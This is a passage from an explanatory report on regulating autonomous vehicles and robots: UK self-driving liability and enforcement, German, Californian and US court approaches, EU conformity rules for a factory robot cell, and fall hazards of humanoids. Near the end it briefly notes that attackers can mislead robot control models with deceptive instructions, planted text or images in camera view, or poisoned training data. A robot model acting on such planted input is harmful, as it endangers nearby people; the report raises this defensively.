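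A car commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence, or attract a penalty charge, if a person were in control. The regulator does not have to show what anyone intended. It can demand information from the entity responsible for the car, then order that entity to prevent similar infractions, make it compensate other road users or fine it. The government has yet to set the maximum fine, which may depend on turnover. In a serious case, the regulator could suspend the authorisation.

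For software, an order to prevent similar infractions is more useful than a traffic ticket because it can cover every car the entity is responsible for. For example, after Waymo's fix for school buses proved incomplete, a regulator with this power could have set a deadline for preventing further infractions. But the Department for Transport does not intend to investigate every infraction. A company might therefore face no penalty when one of its cars runs a red light once, although a human driver would get a fine and points. Other drivers may find that unfair.

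Now suppose that the car also hits a cyclist, who breaks a leg and has a claim worth £40,000. Part 1 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* (*Automated vehicles: liability of insurers etc*) makes the insurer liable for the damage if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The cyclist must show that the car caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The user can also claim for their own injuries, which a driver normally cannot do under compulsory motor insurance.

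The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer under product liability law. If the cyclist was partly to blame, perhaps for riding without lights, a court can reduce the payment, for example by a quarter to £30,000.

The parties may still dispute the cause. If the car brakes sharply for a plastic bag and a cyclist behind it swerves into a van, the insurer could argue that the cyclist was following too closely. The records matter in these disputes too, but in late 2025 the UN's draft guidelines set no minimum time for keeping them. The Department for Transport was considering 39 months, which covers the three-year limit on injury claims plus three months to retrieve the data.

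Nobody would face a careless driving charge over the cyclist. Even if the cyclist had died, an entity that had been honest with the regulator would not face the 14-year offence, and a charge such as corporate manslaughter would require proof of very serious failings. Danaher's retribution gap therefore remains, and Britain has in effect accepted it, relying on compensation and on correcting the fleet. That seems reasonable if the regulator acts firmly, since punishing a blameless passenger would not make anyone safer.

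### Waiting for the regulations

The government cannot yet authorise any vehicle under this process, because both Houses of Parliament must first approve the safety principles. The consultation on the draft principles closed on 9 September 2026, and the law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). The insurance rule is already law, but it applies only to vehicles on an official list, which was still empty in June 2026 (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026).

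Some parts of the regime have moved faster. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), permits for automated passenger services became available on 15 May 2026. A permit exempts a service from taxi, private hire and bus law and can cover trials, but it does not authorise the vehicle to drive itself or make an entity responsible for it. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" to market vehicles that are not officially recognised as able to drive themselves. Tesla's former name for its system, Full Self-Driving, contains one of these terms.

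Uber and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, launched London's first commercial robotaxi service on 3 September 2026 without using the new permit. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars have private hire licences, so a licensed driver must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible even while the software drives. That driver is therefore exposed to the blame that Elish described. No operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process when the service launched.

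The transport secretary issues the permits, but Transport for London must consent to any that cover London. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) calls for the licensing power to pass to Transport for London. The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's streets.

### Germany, California and the American courts

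Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles requires a technical supervisor who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but who need not watch it constantly. The vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries without proof of fault, as for ordinary cars, so an injured person knows whom to claim from. The keeper must also have insurance that covers the supervisor. The supervisor's position is harder, because if many cars need help at once, as in San Francisco, one person could have duties to more vehicles than they can attend to.

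California has concentrated on traffic offences. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, officers have been able to send a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The department controls the manufacturer's permit and can look for patterns in the notices, which are not themselves fines. This system is simpler than the British one and already in force, but it does not help an injured person obtain compensation.

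Where no such scheme applies, American courts divide responsibility after someone has been hurt. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The board concluded that Vasquez's distraction was the probable cause, and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its operators contributed.

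Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so she bore some responsibility. But she was the only person convicted, although Uber had designed the job and chosen how to supervise it. The British Act would not have given her immunity, because a test car that needs someone to watch the road cannot pass the self-driving test.

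In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's earlier driver assistance system, ran through a junction in Florida and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami hearing the Benavides case assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

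Unlike the criminal case in Tempe, the trial let the jury weigh the company's conduct against the driver's, which suits a system that shares the driving with a person. But the verdict came more than six years after the crash, and a verdict in one case does not oblige a company to correct its whole fleet. Under the British scheme, a regulator could act the first time a vehicle ran a red light, before anyone was hurt.

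### When the companies are in different countries

The Leeds car could be a driverless taxi operated by a British firm, with a German carmaker as the authorised entity, software from a Californian company and remote assistants in the Philippines. The British firm would be responsible for the assistants' work because an operator remains responsible for work it contracts out. The German carmaker would be responsible for how the car drives, even if the error were in the Californian company's software.

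The software supplier has no regulated role of its own, so the regulator's first demand for information goes to the entity. The 2024 Act lets the regulator ask for particular people who have done paid work for the entity "in whatever capacity", even if they have no other connection with the United Kingdom, and question them by video. But the entity complies if it takes all the steps that could reasonably be expected of it, so the regulator may get no answer if a Californian engineer still refuses to attend. A British search warrant would not normally cover the company's offices in California either.

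Criminal penalties may also be hard to enforce abroad. Under the Act, the marketing offences can be committed anywhere in the world, but the sections on safety information include no such provision. Foreign firms can still be entities or operators, and their senior managers can be guilty of the information offences. Trying a manager in Britain could require extradition, and collecting a fine might require a foreign court's help.

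The regulator can suspend the authorisation without foreign help because the cars are in Britain. Losing its Californian permit hurt Cruise more than its fines did. The threat of suspension is weaker against a company that has few British cars or is already leaving the market. A careful regulator would therefore want the entity to show, before authorisation, that its contract gives it access to the supplier's records and engineers. The Act gives ministers wide powers to set such conditions.

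The regulator can also share information with a foreign authority that has similar functions, if that authority asks for it. A fault that appears in Leeds could then lead to an investigation in Germany or California, but whether the British regulator could get help in return would depend on the foreign authority's laws.

The injured cyclist is in a better position than the regulator, because the insurer pays the cyclist in Britain. The insurer then has to work out whether the German or the Californian company was at fault and pursue that company abroad.

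## A factory robot cell built from several suppliers' parts

A factory robot cell, like the Leeds taxi, can combine parts from companies in several countries. But under EU law, one company, normally the integrator, must declare the whole cell safe before anyone uses it.

Suppose an integrator is building a cell to deliver to a German factory in spring 2027. The cell will pick metal castings out of a bin and load them into a milling machine. The arm comes from Japan and the gripper from Denmark. A Californian company supplies a camera with learned software that detects people. A German company supplies the safety controller, a simple computer that stops the arm when a sensor detects danger or the arm exceeds a limit. The integrator's own learned program works out how to grasp each casting. Workers bring new bins and often pass close by, so the cell has no fence.

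### What each supplier can declare

ISO 10218, the international standard for such cells, has two parts. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) explains that Part 1 covers the design and manufacture of the robot, here the arm, and Part 2 covers its integration into an application and a cell. The 2025 edition, which replaces one from 2011, spells out functional safety requirements that were previously implied and sets different requirements for different classes of robot. It also adds guidance from separate documents on grippers, manual loading and robots that share a space with people.

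The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, divides the duties in a similar way from 20 January 2027. The arm is partly completed machinery, so its maker supplies assembly instructions and issues a declaration of incorporation stating that the arm meets the requirements relevant to it. The declaration doesn't cover requirements that only the finished cell can satisfy. If the maker sold the arm with a gripper for a job it had foreseen, and left out only the program for that job, the product would count as complete machinery.

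The camera and the safety controller are safety components, which need their own conformity assessment and CE mark. The suppliers' documents still leave the integrator a good deal to establish:

| Part | What its supplier can show | What only the integrator can show |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | How quickly it stops at given speeds and loads | How far it travels when stopping with this gripper and the heaviest casting |
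| Gripper | Its grip force, and whether it stays closed without power | That it holds these oily castings during an emergency stop |
| Camera | How reliably and quickly it detects people in stated conditions | That it covers every approach to this cell, in this factory's light |
| Safety controller | Its reaction time and performance level | That the wiring, settings and whole chain of parts do their job |

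The last item can fail even if every part is good enough by itself. Performance level d requires a safety function to fail dangerously less than once per million hours. Suppose the camera, the controller and the arm's stopping circuit each fail dangerously 0.4 times per million hours. Each qualifies for d, but the arm stops for a person only if all three work, so their failure rates add up to 1.2, which meets only level c.

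### From risk assessment to handover

The integrator first defines the cell's limits, including its task, space and speeds, along with any misuse it can reasonably foresee, such as a worker reaching in to free a jammed casting without stopping the arm. It then lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each and decides which risks it must reduce.

The European Union requires the integrator to first try to design the hazard out, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings, training and protective equipment. In this cell, the integrator might limit the arm to 1 m/s and round off the gripper's edges before choosing any sensors. The assessment must also cover how the machines affect one another, because the milling machine's door could still close on someone's hand after the arm has stopped.

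The integrator tests the real cell before handover. It measures the arm's stopping distance with the heaviest casting at full reach, moves test objects in from every side, and cuts the power to check that the gripper doesn't drop its load. It must also make sure the arm cannot restart while someone is within reach. The Cruise car moved off after its software lost track of the pedestrian, and the camera could lose track of a worker crouching behind the bin in the same way. A cheap precaution is a reset button outside the cell, placed where the person pressing it can see the whole area.

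Finally, the integrator writes the instructions and signs the declaration of conformity. By signing, it takes responsibility for the whole cell's compliance, including software it did not write and may never have seen. An authority can demand source code or programming logic from the technical documentation if it needs them to check compliance, so a careful integrator would agree on access with the camera's maker before buying the camera.

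### How close people may come

Without a fence, the arm must stop before an approaching person can reach it. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. To find the minimum distance, they assume that the person and the arm are moving straight towards each other and add up how far each could travel before the arm is still:

S = h(r + s) + vr + d + m

Here h is the person's speed and v is the robot's. The reaction time, r, runs from when the person reaches the boundary until the brakes start to act, and the stopping time, s, runs from then until the arm is still. The person keeps walking during both periods. The robot moves at full speed during the reaction time and then covers its stopping distance, d. The margins, m, allow for measurement errors and for how far a hand can reach past the boundary before the sensor registers it.

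Suppose a person walks briskly at 1.6 m/s and a robot moves at 1.0 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. In those 0.4 seconds, the person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m, and the robot covers 0.10 m before braking and 0.15 m while braking. With margins of 0.30 m, the total is 1.19 m.

These figures apply to a conventional laser scanner. If the learned camera takes 0.2 seconds longer to recognise a person, both the person and the robot keep moving for that extra time, which adds 0.2 × (1.6 + 1.0) = 0.52 m to the protective distance, making it 1.71 m. For an arm that can reach 1.3 m in every direction, the area to keep clear grows from about 19.5 to 28.5 square metres.

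The integrator can recover some of this space by slowing the robot as people approach. With the same braking force, a robot that has slowed to 0.25 m/s needs only 0.98 m, even with the learned camera. Most of that distance allows for the person's own movement, so slowing the robot further would help little. The required distance also depends on the assumed walking speed. If someone ran towards the robot at 3 m/s while it was moving at full speed, the cell would need 2.55 m rather than 1.71 m.

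A longer distance can also compensate for brief detection errors. If the camera takes ten pictures a second and the software misses a person in one of them, the delay adds 0.26 m to the distance needed. But no distance is long enough if the software never recognises the person. Errors in successive pictures are unlikely to be independent, because a worker crouching in an odd position looks much the same from one picture to the next.

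If people approach the cell 20 times an hour and the software detects 99.99% of them, it will miss someone about every 500 hours. To match the failure rate allowed at performance level d, it would have to miss fewer than one approach in 20 million. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing alone would take 60 million approaches without a miss, or about 340 years of continuous operation in one cell. Many cells could share the testing, but only if their conditions were similar and the software stayed the same.

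### Putting limits around learned software

The learned program that plans the grasps doesn't need this kind of proof if a simpler system limits what it can do. The safety controller reads the arm's position and speed directly and cuts the power if either exceeds its limit. A laser scanner stops the arm if anything comes within 1.19 m. Both protections work whatever movement the learned program chooses. The integrator then has to prove that the scanner, controller and brakes work, which it can do by established methods.

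Under the Machinery Regulation, the control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must not make the machine act beyond "its defined task and movement space". A simple controller can enforce the movement space, but the task is harder to enforce because a position sensor cannot distinguish a casting from a worker's drill lying in the bin.

The camera could also watch a wider area and slow the arm early, so that the scanner rarely has to stop it. If the camera missed someone, the scanner would still stop the arm at 1.19 m, so the factory would lose some production without reducing protection.

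The scanner cannot distinguish a person from a bin on a trolley, so it stops the arm at every delivery. The factory may want to avoid these stops, and the integrator could let the camera cancel them when it recognises a bin. But if the camera then mistook a crouching worker for a bin, it would cancel the scanner's stop and the arm would keep moving. Learned software can add stops without weakening the simple layer, but if it can cancel the scanner's stops, people's safety depends on the learned software again.

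The simple layer also doesn't help when its measurements don't reveal the danger. The arm could stay within all its limits while holding a casting so badly that it falls on someone's foot. The integrator can sometimes extend the layer, for example with a force sensor in the gripper that might detect the poor grip. Stopping may also be the wrong response. An arm that stops while pressing someone against the milling machine keeps them trapped, and a robot that balances on two legs may fall over if it stops. If a job requires people to touch the arm, the integrator has to limit force and speed instead of enforcing a minimum distance.

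An emergency stop button does not fill these gaps, because someone has to notice the danger and reach the button in time. The European Union allows emergency stop devices only as a backup to other safeguards.

### Standards that do not yet cover the learned part

If the camera does have to protect people, its maker needs an accepted way to show that it is reliable enough. International standards bodies have described the problem but have set few requirements that a product can be certified against. IBF Solutions, a machine safety software firm, describes ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, as the first basis for developing and controlling safety functions that use AI. It sets out the relevant properties, risk factors, methods and processes, but as a technical report it contains no requirements. ISO/TR 22100-5, from 2021, covers machine learning in machinery. The draft revision of ISO 12100, the general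 standard on risk assessment for machines, includes the contents of that report and addresses unintended self-developing behaviour.

Even the established robot standard has limited legal effect in Europe. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, its product is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. According to CMS's *Physical AI*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 was not listed at the end of June 2026. The integrator can still follow that edition, and probably should, but must itself show how the cell meets the law.

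The delay is part of a larger backlog. Draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held in April, describe a review of about 670 standards written for the old machinery directive. The Commission plans to relist them under the new law, with restrictions where they don't cover new requirements such as those on AI. At the same meeting, France argued that the draft ISO 12100 conflicts with the Machinery Regulation. The draft would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical, but France reads the Regulation as requiring physical barriers for certain hazards. The experts agreed that the draft needed to be brought into line with the Regulation, and the outcome matters to anyone who wants to replace a fence with a camera.

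The Commission is also writing a guide to the Regulation, which will not be binding but will influence how companies and authorities interpret it. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the expert group approved four draft chapters on 5 November 2026, including one on protection against cyber attack. The text on AI safety functions was not among them because its editors had not fully agreed on it. IBF Solutions also reports that industry representatives had asked for the AI provisions to be postponed until at least 24 months after the work of interpreting them was complete. The January date still stands. Makers had good reason to want the guidance first, but the delay would have let companies go on selling learned safety functions under a directive from 2006.

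### Who examines the camera

The Machinery Regulation lists products that need special treatment in two parts, A and B. The maker of a Part A product must use a notified body. The maker of a Part B product must too, unless it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, in which case it may carry out the assessment alone.

The laser scanner and the safety controller are in Part B. The learned camera is in Part A if its behaviour is "self-evolving". That term is undefined, and Intertek's *Self evolving behaviour in machinery* favours a wide reading, which can include software that stays fixed after training.

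For now, the Californian company would probably need a notified body for this camera on either reading of the disputed term, because Part B includes all protective devices that detect people and no harmonised standard under the Regulation yet covers AI. If suitable standards appear, the narrow reading would let the company certify the camera itself.

If the integrator instead trains its own detector and builds it into the cell, Part A still applies, but only "in respect" of the learned system. The *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, 2026) confirm that a notified body assesses the embedded system, not the whole machine.

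This keeps the outside check affordable and directs it at the least familiar technology. But it leaves out the protective distance, which depends on the camera's delay, the controller's settings, the arm's brakes and the weight of the castings. A notified body could correctly approve a camera that reacts in 0.3 seconds, and the integrator could then wrongly set its boundary at 1.19 m instead of 1.71 m. No outsider would have to check the boundary before the cell started work. The factory could pay for an independent check of the finished cell, which would cost little compared with the cell itself.

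### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Until July 2026, the camera's maker also faced a second set of rules, because the EU's AI Act was due to apply its requirements for high-risk AI directly to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, which lists products that must meet AI requirements through their own sector's law.

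Most of the AI Act therefore no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on such systems, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until standards on high-risk AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, makers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

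*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine, though the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. An article in Gazete Makina, a machinery news site, sides with the trade unions and calls the move a "dangerous step backward", because Section A had guaranteed that the strictest AI duties would apply automatically.

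The change does not itself delay those duties, because the AI Act's own requirements for such products would also have started in August 2028. But the unions are right that protection now depends on the Commission finishing its work, since the AI Act will no longer cover these products in the meantime if the Commission is late. One set of rules for the whole machine could be better for safety if it arrives on time, because a detector's accuracy means little unless the arm's stopping distance is also known.

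The Machinery Regulation's own rules on learned systems apply from January in any case. The cell must prevent any change to its settings that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. It must also be able to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. If a worker were injured, these records would help an investigator find out whether the camera had detected them.

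The Omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which helps determine which systems are high-risk. A component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI meant solely for automation or better performance has no such function. The definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people, so it could include the grasp-planning program even though that program seems to have no safety function. The integrator's best argument against this is that the scanner and safety controller would stop the arm whatever the program did. A well-designed safety layer may therefore reduce the legal work as well as the risk.

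### When someone changes the cell

A year after delivery, the factory might raise the arm's speed from 1.0 to 1.5 m/s to produce more parts. With the same braking force, the protective distance grows from 1.71 to 2.29 m. If nobody moves the boundary, a person may reach the arm before it stops.

This change may not count as a substantial modification, which would require a new conformity assessment. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change counts only if the manufacturer did not plan it and the new danger requires either added guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. Moving an existing boundary from 1.71 to 2.29 m adds no device. On a literal reading, the factory could make the cell much more dangerous without needing a new assessment. National workplace safety law would still apply, and the integrator can prevent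 the problem by locking the speed setting.

Software updates can cause similar trouble even if nobody at the factory decides to change anything. Suppose the Californian company improves the camera's accuracy, but the new version takes 0.1 seconds longer to respond. The cell then needs another 0.26 m of distance, and the camera's maker cannot know how much each customer has to spare. The integrator should therefore require notice of any change in response time and block automatic updates until it has checked them.

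The law at least makes such changes traceable. The machine must identify its safety software, collect evidence of any modification and be able to log new versions for five years. The notified body's approval of a camera design lasts at most five years. Certificates issued under the previous directive remain valid until they expire, but the European Commission says makers may need a supplementary certificate for the new AI and cyber security requirements.

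### The same cell in Ohio

An identical cell for a factory in Ohio needs none of the European assessments or paperwork. The United States relies on employers' duties and on consensus standards, which engineers from interested companies and organisations agree among themselves.

The main standard is R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218. *New U.S. Standard Sets Benchmark for Industrial Robot Safety* (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, 2025) describes the standard's 2025 revision as the first major update in more than a decade. A third part, for users of robot cells, was to follow the parts for manufacturers and integrators. This suits the American system because the user is usually the employer.

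The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, has no standard specifically for industrial robots. It applies general rules, such as those on guarding machinery and cutting off power during maintenance. Employers must also keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. R15.06 is voluntary, but after an accident an inspector can use it as evidence that the industry knew of the hazard and had a practical way to reduce it. Customers also write the standard into their contracts, which makes it binding on the integrator.

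The employer's duty has an advantage over the European assessment of products because it covers the cell as it runs today. The Ohio factory cannot raise the arm's speed and argue that the change was too small to count. European employers have similar duties under separate laws. In the United States, however, nobody has to examine the learned camera before people depend on it. A small factory would struggle to judge whether a detector misses one person in 10,000 or one in 20 million, and OSHA may not ask until someone has been hurt. The Ohio factory may still benefit from the European check, since the Californian company has little reason to build a separate camera for the American market.

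## Humanoid robots, which fall when the power is cut

A robot arm in a factory cell stops when the safety controller cuts its power. A two-legged humanoid robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so if an emergency stop cuts their power, the robot falls, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

Agility Robotics, an American company, ran into this problem with Digit, its humanoid for warehouses and factories. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop as a safety function. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit would fall if it lost communication with the controller, which created a new hazard. The company later put a safety controller inside the robot and changed how it stops.

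### Crouching, holding still or keeping people away

The new method is a category 1 stop, which cuts power to the motors only after the machine has come to rest. This gives a humanoid time to crouch or kneel, so it has only a short way to fall. Agility unveiled its latest model, Digit 5, in September 2026. It can stop or sit down to avoid a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

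For a controlled crouch, the battery, leg motors, tilt sensors and balance software must all keep working until the robot is down, though a fault in one of them may be the reason for stopping. A robot with a dead knee motor, for example, may be unable to kneel safely. The robot also needs a shape that rests stably without power, and it must manage any load it is carrying, which can weigh 50 pounds (23 kg) for Digit 5. According to a March 2025 company release on Business Wire, Digit's onboard controller provides safety functions that meet performance level d, but a safe crouch also depends on the legs and the software that balances them.

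The robot can instead stand still and keep balancing. This lets it resume work at once, but a power failure could still make it fall. It therefore has to be fail-operational, with a second power supply and enough spare motor capacity to keep balancing after a fault, and it must still sit down before its battery runs out. If someone bumps into the robot, it may also have to take a step to stay upright, and it could step on that person's foot.

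Keeping people away requires the least change to the robot but the most to the building. A rigid, evenly weighted robot 1.7 m tall that starts 5 degrees off vertical takes about 1.2 seconds to hit the floor. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers almost 2 m. To avoid being hit, someone who keeps walking towards the robot would have to be about 3.7 m away when it starts to fall. A circle of that radius covers 43 square metres, and it moves with the robot. A real humanoid may need less room if its knees fold, or more if it is holding a box at arm's length. A solid wall needs much less room because people cannot walk through it.

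Without a wall, the robot has to notice people in time. Digit 5 does this with learned software running on an NVIDIA computer. NVIDIA says it and Agility Robotics will check the robot's safety software and AI components against functional safety standards before an outside body certifies them. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that another partner, FORT Robotics, will add a hand-held stop control and systems that extend detection beyond the robot's own sensors. The stop control helps only if someone sees the danger first. A ceiling sensor could see a worker whom a shelf hides from the robot, so it is less likely to fail at the same moment as the robot's own sensors.

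### Why contact limits do not settle the matter

Figure 02, a humanoid from the Californian company Figure, weighs 70 kg and stands about 170 cm tall, according to BMW Group (2024), which tested it in a car plant. If such a robot falls and its centre of mass drops 0.8 m, it releases

E = mgh = 70 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 550 joules.

A 70 kg object moving at 4 m/s has the same energy. By comparison, an arm with 10 kg of moving parts travelling at 1 m/s has 5 joules.

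Engineers have limits for the force and pressure that each part of the body can tolerate from a robot arm, and an integrator slows the arm until any likely contact stays below them. DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, a project page from the German standards body, shows that a committee is now rewriting the 2016 document on such contact. But when a humanoid falls, gravity sets its speed, and the controller cannot slow it after cutting the power.

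A person may absorb only part of the 550 joules the robot releases, and a glancing blow might transfer very little. If the body absorbed all of it over 5 cm, the average force would be about 11,000 newtons, and even a tenth of the energy would produce 1,100 newtons. The limits for arms are mostly no more than a few hundred newtons. Padding reduces the force by lengthening the stopping distance, and BMW Group (2025) mentions soft components on the successor model, Figure 03. Doubling the distance to 10 cm would halve the force but still leave it far above the limits.

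After the impact, a 70 kg robot lying on someone still presses down with about 690 newtons, and it cannot get up without power. Prather and Keller (2025) warn in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* that a falling humanoid could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person. Their study, written for a group at the engineering association IEEE, gives the average humanoid's weight as 66 kg and its height as 163 cm, so the 70 kg example is close to average.

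### ISO 25785-1, the standard still in draft

No published international standard covers the risk of humanoid robots falling in factories when their power is cut. According to *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, from the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of their moving around, and ISO 13482 covers service robots but not in industrial workplaces.

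ISO 25785-1 should fill this gap. The draft does not use the word "humanoid". It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. This includes four-legged robots and wheeled robots that balance, but not a humanoid body on a base that stands by itself. The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It does not cover homes, hospitals, or robots whose travel a human operator controls entirely.

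According to ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the text was a committee draft by June 2026 and committee members were reviewing it. A wider vote and final approval come next. Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the drafting, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication around mid-2028. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* put publication in 2026 or 2027, which now looks too early.

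Part 1 covers only the robot. Part 2 will cover integration, presumably including where the robot may walk and what happens around it. Europe plans to adopt Part 1, and DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* dates the start of that project to January 2026. After adoption, the standard would carry legal weight under the Machinery Regulation only once the EU had listed it. Agility plans to expand in Europe early in 2027, just as the Regulation takes effect, so it will have to make its own case that a balancing robot meets the law.

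### Behind the plexiglass

For now, physical barriers are the main protection for people who work near humanoid robots. Agility says that every Digit it has deployed operates behind barriers when its movement or stability puts employees at risk. Agility's customers include the logistics company GXO, Toyota's Canadian factories and the car-parts maker Schaeffler. In one Schaeffler plant, Digit carries 25-pound baskets from a press to a conveyor behind a plexiglass screen.

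Barriers become impractical in large numbers. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg that a warehouse couldn't surround each of 150 robots with "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If he meant feet, the enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet. For this commercial reason, Agility designed Digit 5 for what it calls cooperative safety, which means working near people at a safe distance without a barrier. Deliveries should begin in 2027. Melonee Wise, then at Agility, had earlier said there were "zero" cooperatively safe humanoids, according to Tech Briefs. Wise distinguished this from collaborative safety, a harder goal that Digit 5 doesn't aim for, where a person and a robot can handle the same object at the same time.

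BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, used Figure 02 in its body shop to place metal sheets for welding. The robot helped assemble 30,000 cars in 2025, according to Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW*. A photograph in Salvador (2026), *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, shows the robot in the plant with safety fencing behind it, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that it worked in an enclosure.

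Figure 03 now sorts parts in one of the plant's logistics halls. Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* reports that it loads them onto a trolley, which an automated vehicle takes to the assembly workers. No worker has to stand next to the robot to receive a part, though someone still has to approach it to clear a jam or repair it. BMW is also testing a wheeled humanoid in Leipzig, according to The Robot Report. Wheels remove the danger of falling if the base is stable without power, and legs may not be worth the extra risk on a flat factory floor.

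### Safe movements with the wrong meaning

Many new humanoids run on vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into a short series of actions, such as positions for the hand to move through. The robot carries out some of these actions, takes new pictures and repeats the process, often many times a second. Developers typically start from a model that has learned from images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots or people doing tasks.

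Such a robot can follow instructions that nobody programmed, but it can also misunderstand them. If a cleaner asks a humanoid for descaler, which is acidic, it might hand over bleach in a similar bottle. The bleach can release chlorine gas if it mixes with an acid already in the bucket. A safety controller that checks speed, force and position would not stop the robot if it moved slowly, gripped gently and kept its balance. ISO 25785-1 will not help much, since it excludes hazards from handling loads such as acids.

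A robot that picks the right bottle 99.9% of the time and hands over 200 a day will hand over a wrong one about every five days. A barcode reader that keeps the gripper closed until the code matches the order would catch most of these errors, and engineers could verify the reader by ordinary methods. But a barcode check would not prevent the robot from handing a child a pan that is too hot, or from stacking boxes neatly in front of a fire exit. Someone has to foresee each such danger before adding a check for it.

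Figure's test of its Helix 2.5 model, published in September 2026, shows how well these models now cope with unfamiliar places. Salvador reports that the robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were new to them. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. The robots succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% when the model was trained without Figure's data on human behaviour.

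This test measured ability, and its success rate doesn't show whether a robot broke a lamp while making the bed, or whether a failed trial ended with a towel on the floor or the robot falling on someone. A safety test would count harmful outcomes separately and include instructions that the robot should refuse or question. A robot's safety score could even fall as its success rate rises, because a more capable robot will also complete more of the dangerous instructions.

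Research has focused more on robots' bodies than on the instructions they follow. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered cybersecurity, standards or ethics. A draft technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, should help assure AI that performs safety functions. Agility, which contributes to the draft, wants it to require measured performance, detection of AI failures and monitoring after deployment. These requirements suit software that detects people, but they are harder to apply to a model that chooses bottles, because nobody has agreed on a complete list of wrong choices.

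An attacker can also cause such errors by giving the model misleading instructions, placing deceptive text or images in view of its cameras, or tampering with its training data. A separate safety controller can still limit the robot's speed and range if the attacker cannot reach it, but it does not protect against harmful actions that are slow and gentle.

### China's system and the ISO route

On 28 February 2026, China's industry ministry released HEIS 2026, a standards system for humanoids. Robot Today describes six parts, which cover common terms, AI models and their data, limbs and components, complete machines, safety and ethics, and applications. The system grades a robot's intelligence from level 1 to level 5. More than 120 research institutions, companies and users helped develop it.

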